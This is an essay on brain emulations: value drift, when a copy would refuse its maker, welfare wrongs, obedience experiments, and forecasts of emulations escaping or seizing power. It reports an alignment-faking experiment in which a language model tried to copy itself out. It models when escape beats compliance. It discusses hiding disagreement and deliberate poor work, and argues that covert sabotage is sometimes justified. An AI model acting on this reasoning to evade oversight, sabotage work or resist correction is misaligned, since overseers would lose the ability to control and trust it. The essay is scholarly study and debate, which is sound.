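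One of Wyeth's readers expects competition to lead to far bigger changes. The reader imagines one organisation that uses only faithful copies of people, and a rival whose minds can hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven, and can split up and merge again. The rival would get more work done, but its minds might soon have little in common with the people they came from. Wyeth replies that governments could ban reckless modifications, or that emulations might learn to improve themselves with almost no change to their values. He thinks a copy could at least write its own software tools safely if it understood why they worked. Such tools would make the copy more capable without directly altering its mind. But using a tool for a century might still change the copy, even if it understood the tool.

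A copy's maker might also edit it to be more loyal. If this worked, the copy would be less like the cryptographer but more useful to the firm, so the firm might prefer it to a faithful copy.

### Changes that the copy would defend

Reflection differs from the other four causes because the copy can give reasons for the result. Suppose the copy spends a subjective year reading about how governments use the ciphers it reviews, and decides to stop working for them. It may still want to protect people from harm, as the cryptographer always did, but have learned that her work harmed them. In that case, its beliefs have changed but its basic aims haven't. Or it may have come to care about strangers as much as about her family, which would be a change in its basic aims. The copy could find it hard to tell which change had occurred, and the firm would lose a reviewer in both cases.

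In the replies to Wyeth's essay, the reader who had changed over ten years said that a fast copy would quickly diverge. Wyeth answered that we usually endorse the way our values change, so divergence isn't necessarily bad. The reader thought this proved very little, because the people endorsing the change already have the new values. The reader roughly estimated that about 70% of this approval is a tautology, since we of course value what we now value, another 20% is a habit of justifying our decisions afterwards, and only 10% is real agreement, meaning that the earlier self, if asked, would say the later values were better. The reader could easily imagine that hundreds of years of drift would produce a horrifying version of themselves.

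Wyeth replied, "Skill issue, past me endorses current me." The reader doubted it and said that people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years, even when they are older. The percentages are guesses, but Quoidbach and colleagues support the reader's claim about prediction. If people don't foresee how much they will change, they can hardly have approved of the changes in advance. But an earlier self might still approve after seeing the result, and Wyeth may be right that his would.

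Human beings can't settle this, because the earlier self is gone. With emulations, the maker could partly settle it by starting a copy from a state saved before the change, showing it what the later copy now wants and why, and asking what it thinks. If the earlier copy agreed after hearing the arguments, that would be much better evidence than the later copy's satisfaction. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the later copy might be very persuasive after a thousand years of practice, and the earlier copy could reject a real improvement because it hadn't had the experiences that led to it.

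The test would also have to compare states far apart in time, because each century's copy might approve of the next one's values even though the copy from the first century would be appalled by those of the fortieth.

Wei Dai, who also replied to Wyeth, worries that a copy could reflect on its values and reach the wrong answer. Most people have a jumble of feelings and intuitions, not a consistent set of preferences. If there are facts about the right way to turn one into the other, a particular emulation might lack the ability or inclination to discover them. Wyeth doubts that there are any such facts. He thinks that working out what someone values requires, more or less, running her mind, but he isn't sure that even one person would always arrive at the same values, and guesses that the result depends on her surroundings.

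If he is right about that, reflection could lead two copies to different values without either making a mistake. One copy of the cryptographer might review ciphers for a hospital and the other for an army. After a century of honest thought, they could disagree about whether secrecy does more good than harm, and the original would have no obvious reason to say that either spoke for her.

Wyeth would choose the first few groups of emulations partly for their skill at philosophy, to keep an early mistake from becoming permanent. He thinks the plan could survive some of them going wrong, as many people do now, and he wouldn't be very troubled if humanity wasted 10% or 20% of what it could achieve in the distant future. Wei Dai is more afraid of emulations that control whole stars and do terrible things with them. Power might corrupt them. Careful thought might also lead people towards selfishness,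 and then choosing good philosophers wouldn't help. Wei Dai adds that other people might not accept the choice, because skill at philosophy tends to go with atheism and the emulations wouldn't represent the religious majority. Wei Dai would rather pause AI development for decades until people understand these questions better.

### Drift from the maker and drift towards harm

A copy's values can move away from its maker's without making it dangerous, and the German studies of values suggest that people whose values change don't usually become crueller with age. If the cryptographer's copy grows more concerned about strangers and refuses to help a government read journalists' mail, the government loses its cooperation but the journalists are safer. If the copy instead grows fonder of that government and stops objecting, it moves closer to its maker and becomes more dangerous to everyone else.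 A maker who measures only obedience would record the refusal as a failure and the more dangerous change as a success.

The makers may change too, if another company buys the firm or voters elect a government with opposite aims, and a copy that was loyal to the old leadership may dislike the new one. A copy running at ordinary human speed would change about as much as the original. At a thousand times that speed, it would live through a lifetime in a few weeks of outside time, so nearly all the change would be in the copy.

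Restarting the copy every morning from one saved state would keep its values fixed, but the original would go on changing. Judging by the survey that measured adults about ten years apart, the correlation between her personality then and a decade later might be only about 0.52, and some of her aims would probably have changed too. The copy would still want what she had wanted at 40. If she had since left cryptography to campaign against the firm, she would have to persuade the copy with arguments she had not heard at that age, or pay for a new scan.

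## When an emulation would refuse

A copy can also refuse without any change in its values, because of how its maker treats it or what he orders it to do. If someone locked the cryptographer in a room, lied to her about the date and told her to read journalists' mail, she would probably refuse. A copy with the same values she had on the day of the scan would have the same reasons to refuse. The table lists six situations that writers on emulations and AI welfare describe, with what the copy would want in each and what might bring it back to work.

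| What the maker does | What the copy would want | What might restore cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it harshly | Rest, company and an end to pain | Hours that it helps to set, and a way to stop any experience it can't bear |
| Gives an order against its conscience | Not to take part, and often that nobody should | Dropping the order, or showing that the copy has misunderstood it |
| Deceives it, and it finds out | The truth about the date, its surroundings and its other copies | Full disclosure, with some way to check it |
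| Leaves it no way out | Another place to run, or retirement | A right to move, and hardware that the maker doesn't control |
| Threatens to delete it | To go on existing | A legally binding promise to store copies and not delete them |
| Denies it rights | Property, contracts and a say in the rules | Those rights, and a court that will hear its complaints |

A maker who runs a virtual world can grant some of these concessions, such as a garden or a long weekend, for the price of some electricity. An order against the copy's conscience is harder to deal with, because the copy may object to anyone carrying it out. If the firm excuses one copy from reading the journalists' mail but gives the job to another, the first may still stop fixing bugs because it now despises the firm.

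Trust is hard to restore after a copy catches its maker in a lie, because he controls everything it sees. The copy has little reason to believe his apology, or that the lawyer he puts on the screen is a real person. The cryptographer could prepare for this by memorising a friend's public key before the scan, so that her copy could check whether a message came from the friend. But the copy would have to run the check on its maker's computer, where he could tamper with it.

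Chomanski's main concern in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) is that an emulation has no way out of its dependence on whoever runs its server. He starts from a definition on which you are extremely vulnerable to someone if you need something to flourish, only that person can supply it, and they can withhold it as they please. An emulation is in this position for every second of its existence. Small children depend on their parents almost as much, but they grow up, and adults who trust a pilot with their lives have chosen to board the plane.

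Chomanski imagines a genie who offers Balthasar a deal. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also put a device in the child's body that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it by remote control. Balthasar could accept if everyone reliably did what justice required, but accepting would be clearly wrong in a world of sadists. Chomanski thinks that in our world the answer depends on whether institutions give people like Balthasar selfish reasons to behave well, and he says the same about creating emulations.

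This makes Chomanski doubtful about Sandberg's (2014) proposal in *Ethics of brain emulations* that emulations should own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. The people who enforced such a law would be no more trustworthy than the makers. Chomanski would let emulations choose their citizenship and the firms they buy protection from, so that governments and firms would have to compete for their taxes and fees.

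An emulation would need money for this, and one whose wage barely covered its hardware would have almost none left. It would also have to reach the agency before its maker paused it, so someone other than the maker would probably need to hold the hardware from the start.

Makers might accept some of these limits out of self-interest. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, records the view that people are unlikely to grant AI systems rights out of kindness if doing so requires sacrifice, given how they have treated other creatures. On this view, advocates should press for rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, because these would make people safer too.

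### The case of Emma

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that creates nearly all of these grievances at once, mostly to make an emulation safe. In their story, set in 2080, governments banned more advanced language models decades earlier after AI disasters, so the company, OpenMind, turns to emulating brains. It averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts the result by trial and error. After several million years of simulated brain activity, the emulation, Emma, has a mind like that of someone dreaming or psychotic. After another million years or so, she can think clearly, and the company begins safety tests.

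OpenMind stages these tests without telling her. She often believes that she has escaped into the real world and has chances to copy herself, rewrite her goals or kill her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They also erase her memory regularly when she behaves well, in case she has started to plan something. A largely automated process removes unwanted thoughts by making her feel stress or fear whenever she has them. OpenMind tests her loyalty under betrayal and bereavement, and gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. It finds that she does office work best when she thinks she has just had a nap and come back from holiday. After about 10 billion more subjective years of tests on many interacting copies, it puts her on general sale, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

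Emma does resist. When OpenMind tells her what and where she is, she says she would prefer to leave. She tries to escape, but security measures stop her, and eventually she rarely tries. She starts to believe that humans would be wrong to dominate AI systems, and OpenMind deletes the belief.

Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this treatment: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. OpenMind wrongs Emma by creating her for its own purposes, knowing that it will harm her and that the harm won't mainly be for her benefit. It then deletes many versions of her, each arguably a separate person. Self-defence doesn't justify the deletions, since most of the versions threaten nobody and OpenMind is responsible for any danger the others pose. OpenMind also exploits Emma when it hires her out, even if she says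 she loves filing taxes, because it used fear and deceit to shape that attitude.

Some of these wrongs are hard to separate from the safety work. Emma could behave well in any test she recognised, so OpenMind has to deceive her. It can't write good values directly into her brain, so it has to shape them by manipulation. Asking for her consent wouldn't solve this, because she can't consent to anything until the process has made her able to, and she can't give informed consent to tests that work only if she doesn't know about them. Bradley and Saad add that her strange history might let her suffer in ways no human can imagine, and that OpenMind would have to rule this out too.

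They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should delay them until these problems are resolved, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible. Their suggestions include a worldwide moratorium, bans on particular designs, legal protection for emulations, and a tax that rises with the evidence that a system has moral interests and with how harshly it is treated. They think the problem remains even if we doubt that emulations are conscious. In their view, it is reasonable to assign a probability of at least 50% to Emma being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to assign less than 1% to her interests being at least comparable to a human's. Even at 1%, 10 billion subjective years of testing amount to an expected 100 million years in the life of a being with such interests, or more than a million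 human lifetimes.

The story is about what OpenMind may do to Emma, and is much weaker as a forecast of how she would respond. By the end she hardly refuses anything, because OpenMind has removed the thoughts that led her to refuse. We therefore can't tell from her compliance whether she has been treated fairly, and she would have had excellent reasons to refuse if the process had failed.

### What OpenMind could reply

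OpenMind might say that Emma's life is good on the whole, and that the company's only realistic alternative was not to create her. It could even add a lot of pleasure to make sure her life is good. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since most people buy cheap meat rather than meat from animals that had happy lives. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that having once got a colleague a pay rise doesn't justify punching her. And pleasure given to the final Emma doesn't benefit the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

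The company could also argue that if it slows down, a less scrupulous rival will build emulations first. This is a serious argument in a real race, but Bradley and Saad point out that it also helps create the race, because if every company reasons this way, each has good reason to fear the others.

Another reply is that kindness and safety usually go together. *Understand, align, cooperate*, an essay on AI welfare, acknowledges real tensions between the two but calls the choice between them a false one, because many of the best measures protect both humans and AI systems. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that if an AI system has states that work like distress, they will affect its behaviour whether or not it feels anything, so its makers should pay attention to them for safety's sake. That seems right for an emulation, since a copy in distress would look harder for a way out.

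But secret tests would still require some deception. A maker could reduce it by telling the copy that tests will happen but not when, as many firms do when they send staff fake phishing emails. The cryptographer would probably accept this on her copy's behalf, and the copy might accept it too if failing a test led to a conversation rather than changes to its mind.

Copying one healthy adult would also avoid some of what happens to Emma. The copy would start with coherent thoughts and a conscience, so its maker could skip most of the brainwashing. He would still have to get the copying right, and his early failed copies might be as confused and miserable as the early Emmas.

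### "Accept my values or be destroyed"

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) makes a prediction about behaviour, which Bradley and Saad's story does not. Sekatskaya asks readers to imagine waking up as a highly intelligent being and finding a message in which their designers tell them to adopt a list of values or be destroyed. She says she would feel anger, fear and disappointment, but above all mistrust. She wouldn't wholeheartedly adopt the values, and she doubts that an AI would.

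According to Sekatskaya, such a threat can work only if the mind wants to preserve itself and the designers have a permanent advantage in knowledge and physical power. But a mind that wants to preserve itself and its goals has a reason to hide any disagreement. Suppose the designers have probability a of editing a mind that disagrees openly, and probability d of catching and editing one that hides its disagreement. A mind that cares only about avoiding the edit will hide its disagreement whenever d is less than a. If the designers always edit open dissenters, hiding is better unless they are certain to catch it. They could make honesty the better choice by tolerating more open disagreement, which is one reason to give a copy a protected right to object.

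Her evidence comes from language models. In a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus behaved differently when it inferred that nobody was monitoring it, and its private reasoning included the goal of protecting its values from retraining. In one setting, it tried to copy itself off Anthropic's computers 35% to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training.

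Sekatskaya's thought experiment fits an emulation better than it fits these models. A sceptic can question her step from how a human being would react to how an AI would, but an emulation already has a human mind. But she expects designers to lose their advantage mainly because AI will become far faster and more intelligent than they are, and a copy that is no cleverer than its original might stay under control for much longer. She also assumes that values imposed by threats remain foreign to the mind, but children often adopt the rules their parents punished them for breaking. An adult copy is less likely to do this, because it already has values of its own when the threats begin.

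She proposes replacing threats with a contract. AI systems would gain a right to continuity, which would make deleting one a crime. They would also gain inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a model) and the computing power they need to exist. In return they would pay taxes, obey the law and answer for the harm they did. Both sides would extend trust gradually. She thinks AI systems would keep to the contract because they would lose more from war than from peace, because they would still depend on human industry, and because other AI systems would help stop any that broke it. She admits that nothing can guarantee they would.

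The difficult part for emulations is deciding who counts as having the rights, which Sekatskaya leaves to later debate. If deletion is a crime, makers could not legally end the short-lived spurs that Hanson expects to do most of the work, even if the spurs had agreed to it beforehand. A maker could store them and claim that they still existed, but a copy that never runs again gains very little from being stored. Gizmodo raises the related question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. Ownership is also a problem, because if each copy has a right to hardware that costs 100 a day, an emulation that makes a thousand copies of itself creates claims to 100,000 a day. A workable contract would have to limit copying by both makers and emulations.

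### What obedience experiments suggest

Sekatskaya relies partly on how she herself would react, and people are bad at predicting their own defiance. The psychologist Stanley Milgram described one of his experiments to 110 people and asked when they would stop obeying. All of them expected to stop well before the end.

In the first version, which he ran at Yale University in the early 1960s, 40 local men each received $4.50 to take part in what they thought was a study of memory. Each man played a teacher, and an actor in the next room played the learner. Every time the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to give him a fake shock that was meant to seem real, by pressing the next in a row of 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he fell silent. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four set phrases,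 from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Twenty-six of the 40 men, or 65%, continued to 450 volts.

Milgram then varied the conditions.

| Variation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room (the first version) | 65% |
| Plain office in another town, with no visible link to Yale | 48% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Learner agreed to take part only if he could stop when he asked | 40% |
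| Teacher had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gave his orders by telephone | about 21% |
| An apparent fellow participant gave the orders | 20% |
| Two other teachers refused first | 10% |
| Two experimenters gave contradictory orders | 0% |

An emulation is more likely to obey a respected scientist who is present than a voice from outside its world, and more likely to refuse after seeing other emulations refuse.

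In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment. In the version of Milgram's he copied, the learner first demands to be let out at 150 volts, and 79% of the people who went past that point continued to the end. Burger therefore stopped everyone at 150 volts, which spared them the worst of the stress. He found that 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. If 79% of those people had finished, about 55% of all participants would have obeyed completely. Burger also screened out people who might find the experiment too upsetting, and told everyone several times that they could leave and keep their $50.

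Later research suggests that Milgram's participants were less submissive than they seemed. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of his variations and found that 43.6% of people obeyed to the end, so most refused at some point. Packer (2008) found that they were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to leave, which suggests that many were responding to that request and not just to his pain. Perry and colleagues (2020) examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, which showed that in 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed the shocks were painful gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. Some of the obedience therefore came from people who suspected that nobody was getting hurt.

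Researchers also disagree about why the others obeyed. Milgram thought people under authority stop feeling responsible and see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think people obey because they identify with the experimenter and believe in the research. Responses to the fourth phrase, the plainest order of the four, favour this view. When Burger and two colleagues re-examined his study, they found that nobody who heard that phrase had continued. Other psychologists stress that the shocks increased in small steps, so someone who had just given 150 volts couldn't easily explain why 165 was wrong.

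An emulation on its first morning would be in a similar position to Milgram's teachers. It has volunteered, it respects the people in charge, and it may not expect to stay long. A maker who restarted it every day could probably get it to do things its original would be ashamed of, if he led up to them gradually and explained why the project mattered.

Milgram's obedience experiments were very different from years of captivity. His participants could walk out, nobody was hurting them, and they went home after about an hour. The experiments are also of little use for predicting obedience to repeated orders. Suppose a maker gives copies an order like Milgram's on each of ten days. If obedience depends entirely on character, the 65% who obey once will obey every time. If it is a matter of chance each day, only 0.65^10, or about 1.3%, will obey all ten orders. The true figure could be almost anywhere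 between these. Resentment would lower it over the years, and habit might raise it.

After a few years, the copy would also be more like the learner in Milgram's experiments than the teacher, because it would be the one asking to leave. The maker's technicians would be in the teacher's position. Milgram's results are a reason to doubt that they would all stop when an emulation begged them to, especially if they weren't sure it could feel anything.

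### Willing to refuse but unable to

Milgram's participants could refuse, but many didn't. An emulation might be willing to refuse but unable to make its refusal final, because its maker can pause it, or restart it and ask again. Suppose a copy would refuse a certain order 95% of the time, depending on the wording and on what had happened that morning. If the maker tries 50 independent variations, the chance that it refuses all of them is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the maker has about a 92% chance of getting at least one yes.

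Restarting the copy and rewording the request wouldn't overcome a refusal that doesn't depend on wording. If the cryptographer would never help a government read journalists' mail, her copy would refuse however many times the maker restarted it. He would have to edit its mind, lie about the job or find somebody else. A thoughtful copy might also guess that it had refused before. An unusually clever argument for doing something terrible could be the maker's fiftieth attempt, which is a good reason to distrust the argument.

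If the job takes skill, the maker also needs more than the emulation's agreement. He can keep a copy running against its will, but the history of forced labour suggests that he can't easily make it pay attention. Withholding care and judgement is the one power the copy has no matter which server it runs on.

### Open refusal, poor work and bargaining

A copy that wants to resist can refuse openly, do the job badly or try to make a deal. Open refusal is the easiest of these to overrule. It also gives the maker the most information, since he learns what the copy objects to and can correct his order or the copy's mistake.

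Deliberately poor work is safer for the copy if the maker can't judge the result. When Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone, some participants pressed switches for weaker shocks than he had ordered and assured him that they were following instructions. This let them protect the learner without arguing. But hidden resistance can hurt people who have nothing to do with the dispute. If the copy approves a flawed cipher to spite its maker, a bank's customers may lose their savings. If the maker discovered such sabotage even once, he would have to doubt everything the copy had told him, and would probably watch it more closely and restart it more often.

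Bargaining could leave both sides better off, but a single copy has little bargaining power. Suppose its work is worth 300 a day to the firm, and the best alternative is worth 200 at the same cost. If all the copies acted together, they could hold out for up to 100 a day each in extra pay or rest. One copy alone can get nothing, because the firm can start another. The firm can also run the same negotiation a hundred times from one saved state to find the lowest offer the copy will accept. An emulation could bargain properly only if it remembered past offers, could talk to the other copies, and had someone outside to enforce the deal.

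### When refusal would be justified

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. A faithful copy of the cryptographer differs from her in that it runs on a computer and has a maker. If neither difference is relevant, the copy may refuse whatever she may refuse. Schwitzgebel and Garza even think we would owe more to human-level artificial minds than to human strangers, probably because we would be responsible for their existence and much of their character, as parents are.

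The clearest case for refusal is an order to harm innocent people. The copy could rightly refuse to spy on journalists even if its maker paid it well and treated it kindly. Sekatskaya goes further and argues that, if there are objective moral truths and an AI discovers that its instructions conflict with them, it has a duty to disobey. The copy could be mistaken, though, particularly if it knows only what its maker has told it. That is a reason to refuse openly rather than sabotage the work, because other people can then check its reasoning. Secret resistance is easier to defend when the wrong is grave and objecting would only get the copy restarted. People who hid refugees and lied to the police had a similar defence.

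Bad treatment justifies refusal even if the task is harmless. A copy that works under threat, without pay or any way to leave, owes its maker no labour. A promise by the person it was copied from wouldn't change this much, since she could agree to such conditions only for herself. If the maker treats the copy decently and asks for one dull afternoon of work that it remembers agreeing to, a refusal looks more like a broken promise.

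Makers could answer that they have to confine an emulation because it might be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that imprisoning an innocent person wrongs her however much freedom she has inside the prison. Quarantine may be an exception, because we sometimes confine innocent people who carry a dangerous disease. But a patient in quarantine doesn't have to work for the hospital, and the hospital owes her comfort, honesty and regular reviews. By the same reasoning, an emulation might be wrong to break out and still be entitled to refuse every job.

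A maker who wants a decent emulation also has a selfish reason to respect some refusals. If he stages an order to commit a crime and deletes the copies that refuse, he will be left with the ones that would commit it.

### A mind that enjoys serving

The maker might hope to avoid all this by creating a mind that is happy to serve. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales calls a mind a "willing servant" if it wants to serve and has no contrary desires, unlike somebody who serves for wages or to avoid punishment. Bradley and Saad discuss two thought experiments about such minds. Steve Petersen imagines a "Person-o-matic", which produces artificial people to order, and argues that it would be permissible to order people who want above all to serve us. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that longs to dive into the sun for the sake of science. It knows that its makers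 gave it this longing and is delighted that they did.

It is hard to say whom this harms, because Sun Probe gets what it most wants and none of us chose our first desires either. But Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would be wrong to create such a mind for a trivial mission, because a being that gladly dies for something trivial lacks self-respect. They also think its makers should let it reflect on its values and change them. If its makers do, it may decide that it doesn't want to dive into the sun, so they can no longer count on its service. Bales, as his title suggests, objects to willing servitude itself, on the grounds of the servant's autonomy.

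None of this would help OpenMind, because Emma doesn't start out as a willing servant, and most of the wrongs occur when the company makes her into one. A copy of the cryptographer wouldn't start out willing either, since she wants her evenings, her daughter and her house. The maker could look for an original with hardly any such wishes, or edit them out of the cryptographer's copy.

The cryptographer's copy would almost certainly refuse an edit that made it indifferent to her daughter. To explain why an AI might keep its moral values, Sekatskaya imagines a pill that would stop people caring about babies. Anyone who cares about babies would refuse the pill, even for a reward, because of what they might do after taking it. The copy would have the same reason to refuse the edit. If the maker went ahead anyway, he would get a contented servant by overriding a mind that objected.

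He might also regret the result, because a mind that wants only to please whoever gives the orders will please a thief who steals the file, and it won't object when its rightful owner asks for something monstrous. Bales distinguishes a desire to serve people from a desire to do particular things that happen to serve them, such as vacuuming or folding laundry. The second kind leaves more room for refusal. If the copy loved secure ciphers for their own sake, it would review them all day without complaint but refuse to weaken one.

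## If the emulation became stronger than its makers

A maker who can pause a copy can decide the outcome of any dispute with it. The copy's fear of deletion and its hope of pay both depend on this power, so both would weaken if the copy became too fast or too well hidden for anyone to stop.

### When threats stop working

Suppose a copy is thinking of defecting, for example by escaping to another server. Let p be the chance that somebody stops it, L what it loses if they do, and G what it gains by defecting. A copy that cares only about itself does better to comply as long as

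pL > G.

If L is 10 and G is 5, a 90% chance of being stopped gives an expected loss of 9, so the copy does better to comply. At 30% the expected loss is only 3, so it does better to defect. It breaks even at 50%. This assumes that the copy keeps the gain even if the maker stops it. If it loses the gain when stopped, it breaks even at one in three, and at 30% it would still do slightly better to defect. The copy's character is the same at 90% and at 30%, so a maker who had seen it only at 90% might wrongly think it loyal.

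L is how much worse off a stopped copy is than an obedient one, so a maker who treats obedient copies badly weakens his own threats. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes this point about AI systems, whose owners can legally shut them down or reprogram them when a better system becomes available. A system that already expects this has little more to fear from punishment. If a copy values its continued existence at 10 but has an 80% chance of being deleted tonight whatever it does, it loses only 2 on average when it is deleted as punishment, and even a 90% chance of that loss won't outweigh a gain of 5.

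Speed reduces p by giving the copy more time. If a guard takes ten minutes to notice an escape and respond, a copy running at 1,000 times human speed has almost a week to get away. Copying can reduce p too. If the maker has a 90% chance of stopping each copy that tries to escape, and the attempts are independent, he has only a 35% chance of stopping all ten. But each copy still has a 90% chance of failing, so the lower p encourages only copies that would be content for another to escape, like the members of Shulman's superorganisms.

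A plot with more members is also harder to keep secret. If each of 100 copies independently had a 1% chance of warning the maker, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But copies of one person would probably make similar decisions, so the maker might hear from nobody or from dozens.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that even a vast population of fast copies could be vulnerable. In Hanson's scenario, emulations might all live in a few giant cities, which a few large bombs could destroy. Humans could therefore keep some power to deter a revolt even after they could no longer outthink the emulations. But frightened emulations would then have a reason to seize the bombs first.

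Care for the maker changes the sum. Let H be the harm that defection would do to him, and w the weight the copy gives to his interests compared with its own. Compliance now pays when

pL + wH > G.

At a 30% chance of being stopped, complying was worth 2 less to the copy than defecting. If the maker would lose 8 from a defection, any w above 0.25 makes up the difference. With no chance of being stopped, w would have to exceed 0.625. The maker's loss, weighted by w, doesn't shrink as the copy grows stronger, which is why Wyeth can imagine an emulation that controls the world and still protects its original.

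However, H measures harm, not disobedience. A copy that is fond of its original but thinks she is ruining her life may expect her to benefit if it overrules her, in which case its affection is a reason to defect. A conscience can work the same way, because a copy that badly wants to end malaria gains more by defecting once it is strong enough to end malaria without permission.

### Strength among rough equals

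In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes observed that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or with the help of others. If one man in a village is three times as strong as any of his neighbours, four of them can hold him down. People are good at forming such alliances, and anyone who knows others could combine against him has a reason to be fair even if he isn't kind. A thousand copies of an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could do as much thinking in a day as a million people. The copies might also start out agreeing, without having to settle on a plan first as people would.

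*3. Uploading*, an essay in the series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, argues that having human values would not make emulations safe. Stalin had human desires and served his citizens terribly. People invented locks because they are not aligned with one another. People sometimes want what another person wants for that person's sake, but this is unusual enough to have its own name, love, and even very good parents keep some wishes for themselves. Law makes up for this lack of alignment among people of ordinary ability, although police in most places solve few crimes less serious than murder.

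Upgraded emulations would therefore pose an alignment problem of their own. The essay gives only one practical way to stop the cleverest minds from exploiting the rest once IQs differ by more than a factor of two or three: a well-aligned artificial legal system at least twice as clever as the cleverest upload. It rates uploading without such a system as more dangerous than AI without uploading. Most uploads would suffer too, since they would also be at the mercy of whichever one improved itself fastest.

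These factors can't be taken literally, because IQ ranks people against one another, and someone with a score of 140 isn't twice as clever as someone with 70. But the argument requires only a gap in power too wide for weaker parties to close by forming alliances. Running emulations faster and making many copies could produce that gap even if no single emulation were more intelligent than its original.

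Salamon and Wyeth want emulations to come before aligned AI, because they hope emulations could help people make AI safe. If the essay is right, this plan has a serious difficulty, since aligned AI has to come first. They could avoid the problem by keeping the early emulations few and slow, but they would lose much of the extra thinking time they wanted. One reader suggested that experimenters with full access to an emulation's brain could edit and control it until it was safer than an unfamiliar artificial network. This is close to what OpenMind did to Emma, and the reader called it dystopian but would accept it to save humanity.

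The essay also proposes that an original and all her copies should share one vote, so that nobody can win an election by copying herself. That would settle who governs only as long as the losers accepted the result. The essay's author argues in the comments that a technological society has to treat people fairly because even a few angry experts can do enormous damage. A reader replied that owners could switch off troublesome emulations or copy them less often. So this argument for fairness applies only to emulations that are hard to switch off, although the others need protection more.

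### Whether power changes behaviour

A copy might be decent at first and become less so as it grows stronger. Historical dictators are poor evidence of this, because people who fight their way to the top are probably unusual to begin with. Psychologists can assign power at random, but only in small amounts, and some of their best-known results have not held up.

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked some participants to recall having power over another person, and others to recall someone having power over them. Each then drew a capital E on their forehead. Of those who recalled having power, 33% drew it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people less likely to take another person's point of view. But they had tested only 57 people, and the difference almost vanished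 when Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 3,000 in *Many Labs 3* (2016).

Key findings on "power posing" also failed to replicate. Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) reported that 42 people who briefly held expansive or cramped postures differed afterwards in their hormone levels and willingness to gamble. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested 200 people and found that expansive postures made them feel more powerful but didn't change their hormone levels or willingness to gamble. Carney later wrote that she no longer believed the effect was real.

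In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo assigned young men at random to be guards or prisoners, and stopped after six days because some of the guards had become cruel. But the experimenters had coached the guards in how to treat the prisoners, as Thibault Le Texier (2019) showed from the project's archives in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*. When Reicher and Haslam ran a mock prison for the BBC without such coaching, the guards couldn't agree on how to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

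Some experiments with real money suggest that power can make people more selfish. Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, let leaders divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom to choose were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Those who had scored as honest resisted doing so at first, but less as the game went on. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a great deal.

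This evidence gives a maker some reason to choose a conscientious person to emulate, but no reason to rely on that choice alone. He can't predict from her behavior in a game over small sums how her emulation would behave after a subjective century in control of a country's computers.

### Caplan's forecast of conquest

In Hanson's scenario, biological humans live on their investments, and he hopes that emulations will treat them as we treat retirees. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would endanger the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because they know and like many retirees. Emulations might spare humans for the same reasons.

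Caplan objects that a fast society would have far more time to change its mind. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. Since emulations would live through millennia in one human year, he puts the chance of seizure at around 40% a year, which implies about 100 generations. The table shows how much this yearly figure depends on his two assumptions. If a generation lasts 25 years, a human year contains 40 generations at 1,000 times human speed and 100 at 2,500 times.

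| Chance per generation | After 40 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 87% | 99% |

Nobody has evidence for any of the rows. The method also treats each generation as a separate risk. If the danger depends mostly on how the first emulations set up their institutions, a society that starts well might stay safe for thousands of years, while one that starts badly might seize everything in the first week. Caplan's calculation is more convincing for value drift, which does build up with subjective time.

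Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He expected the era of emulations to last a year or two and said he could say little about what would follow. Caplan replied in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that humans were likely to be wiped out one year in, and asked what was wrong with the argument. A 40% chance is a little less than "likely", though at the same rate it would reach about 63% by the end of the second year. Caplan had also moved from people losing their property to people losing their lives, which could follow if they had nothing else to live on.

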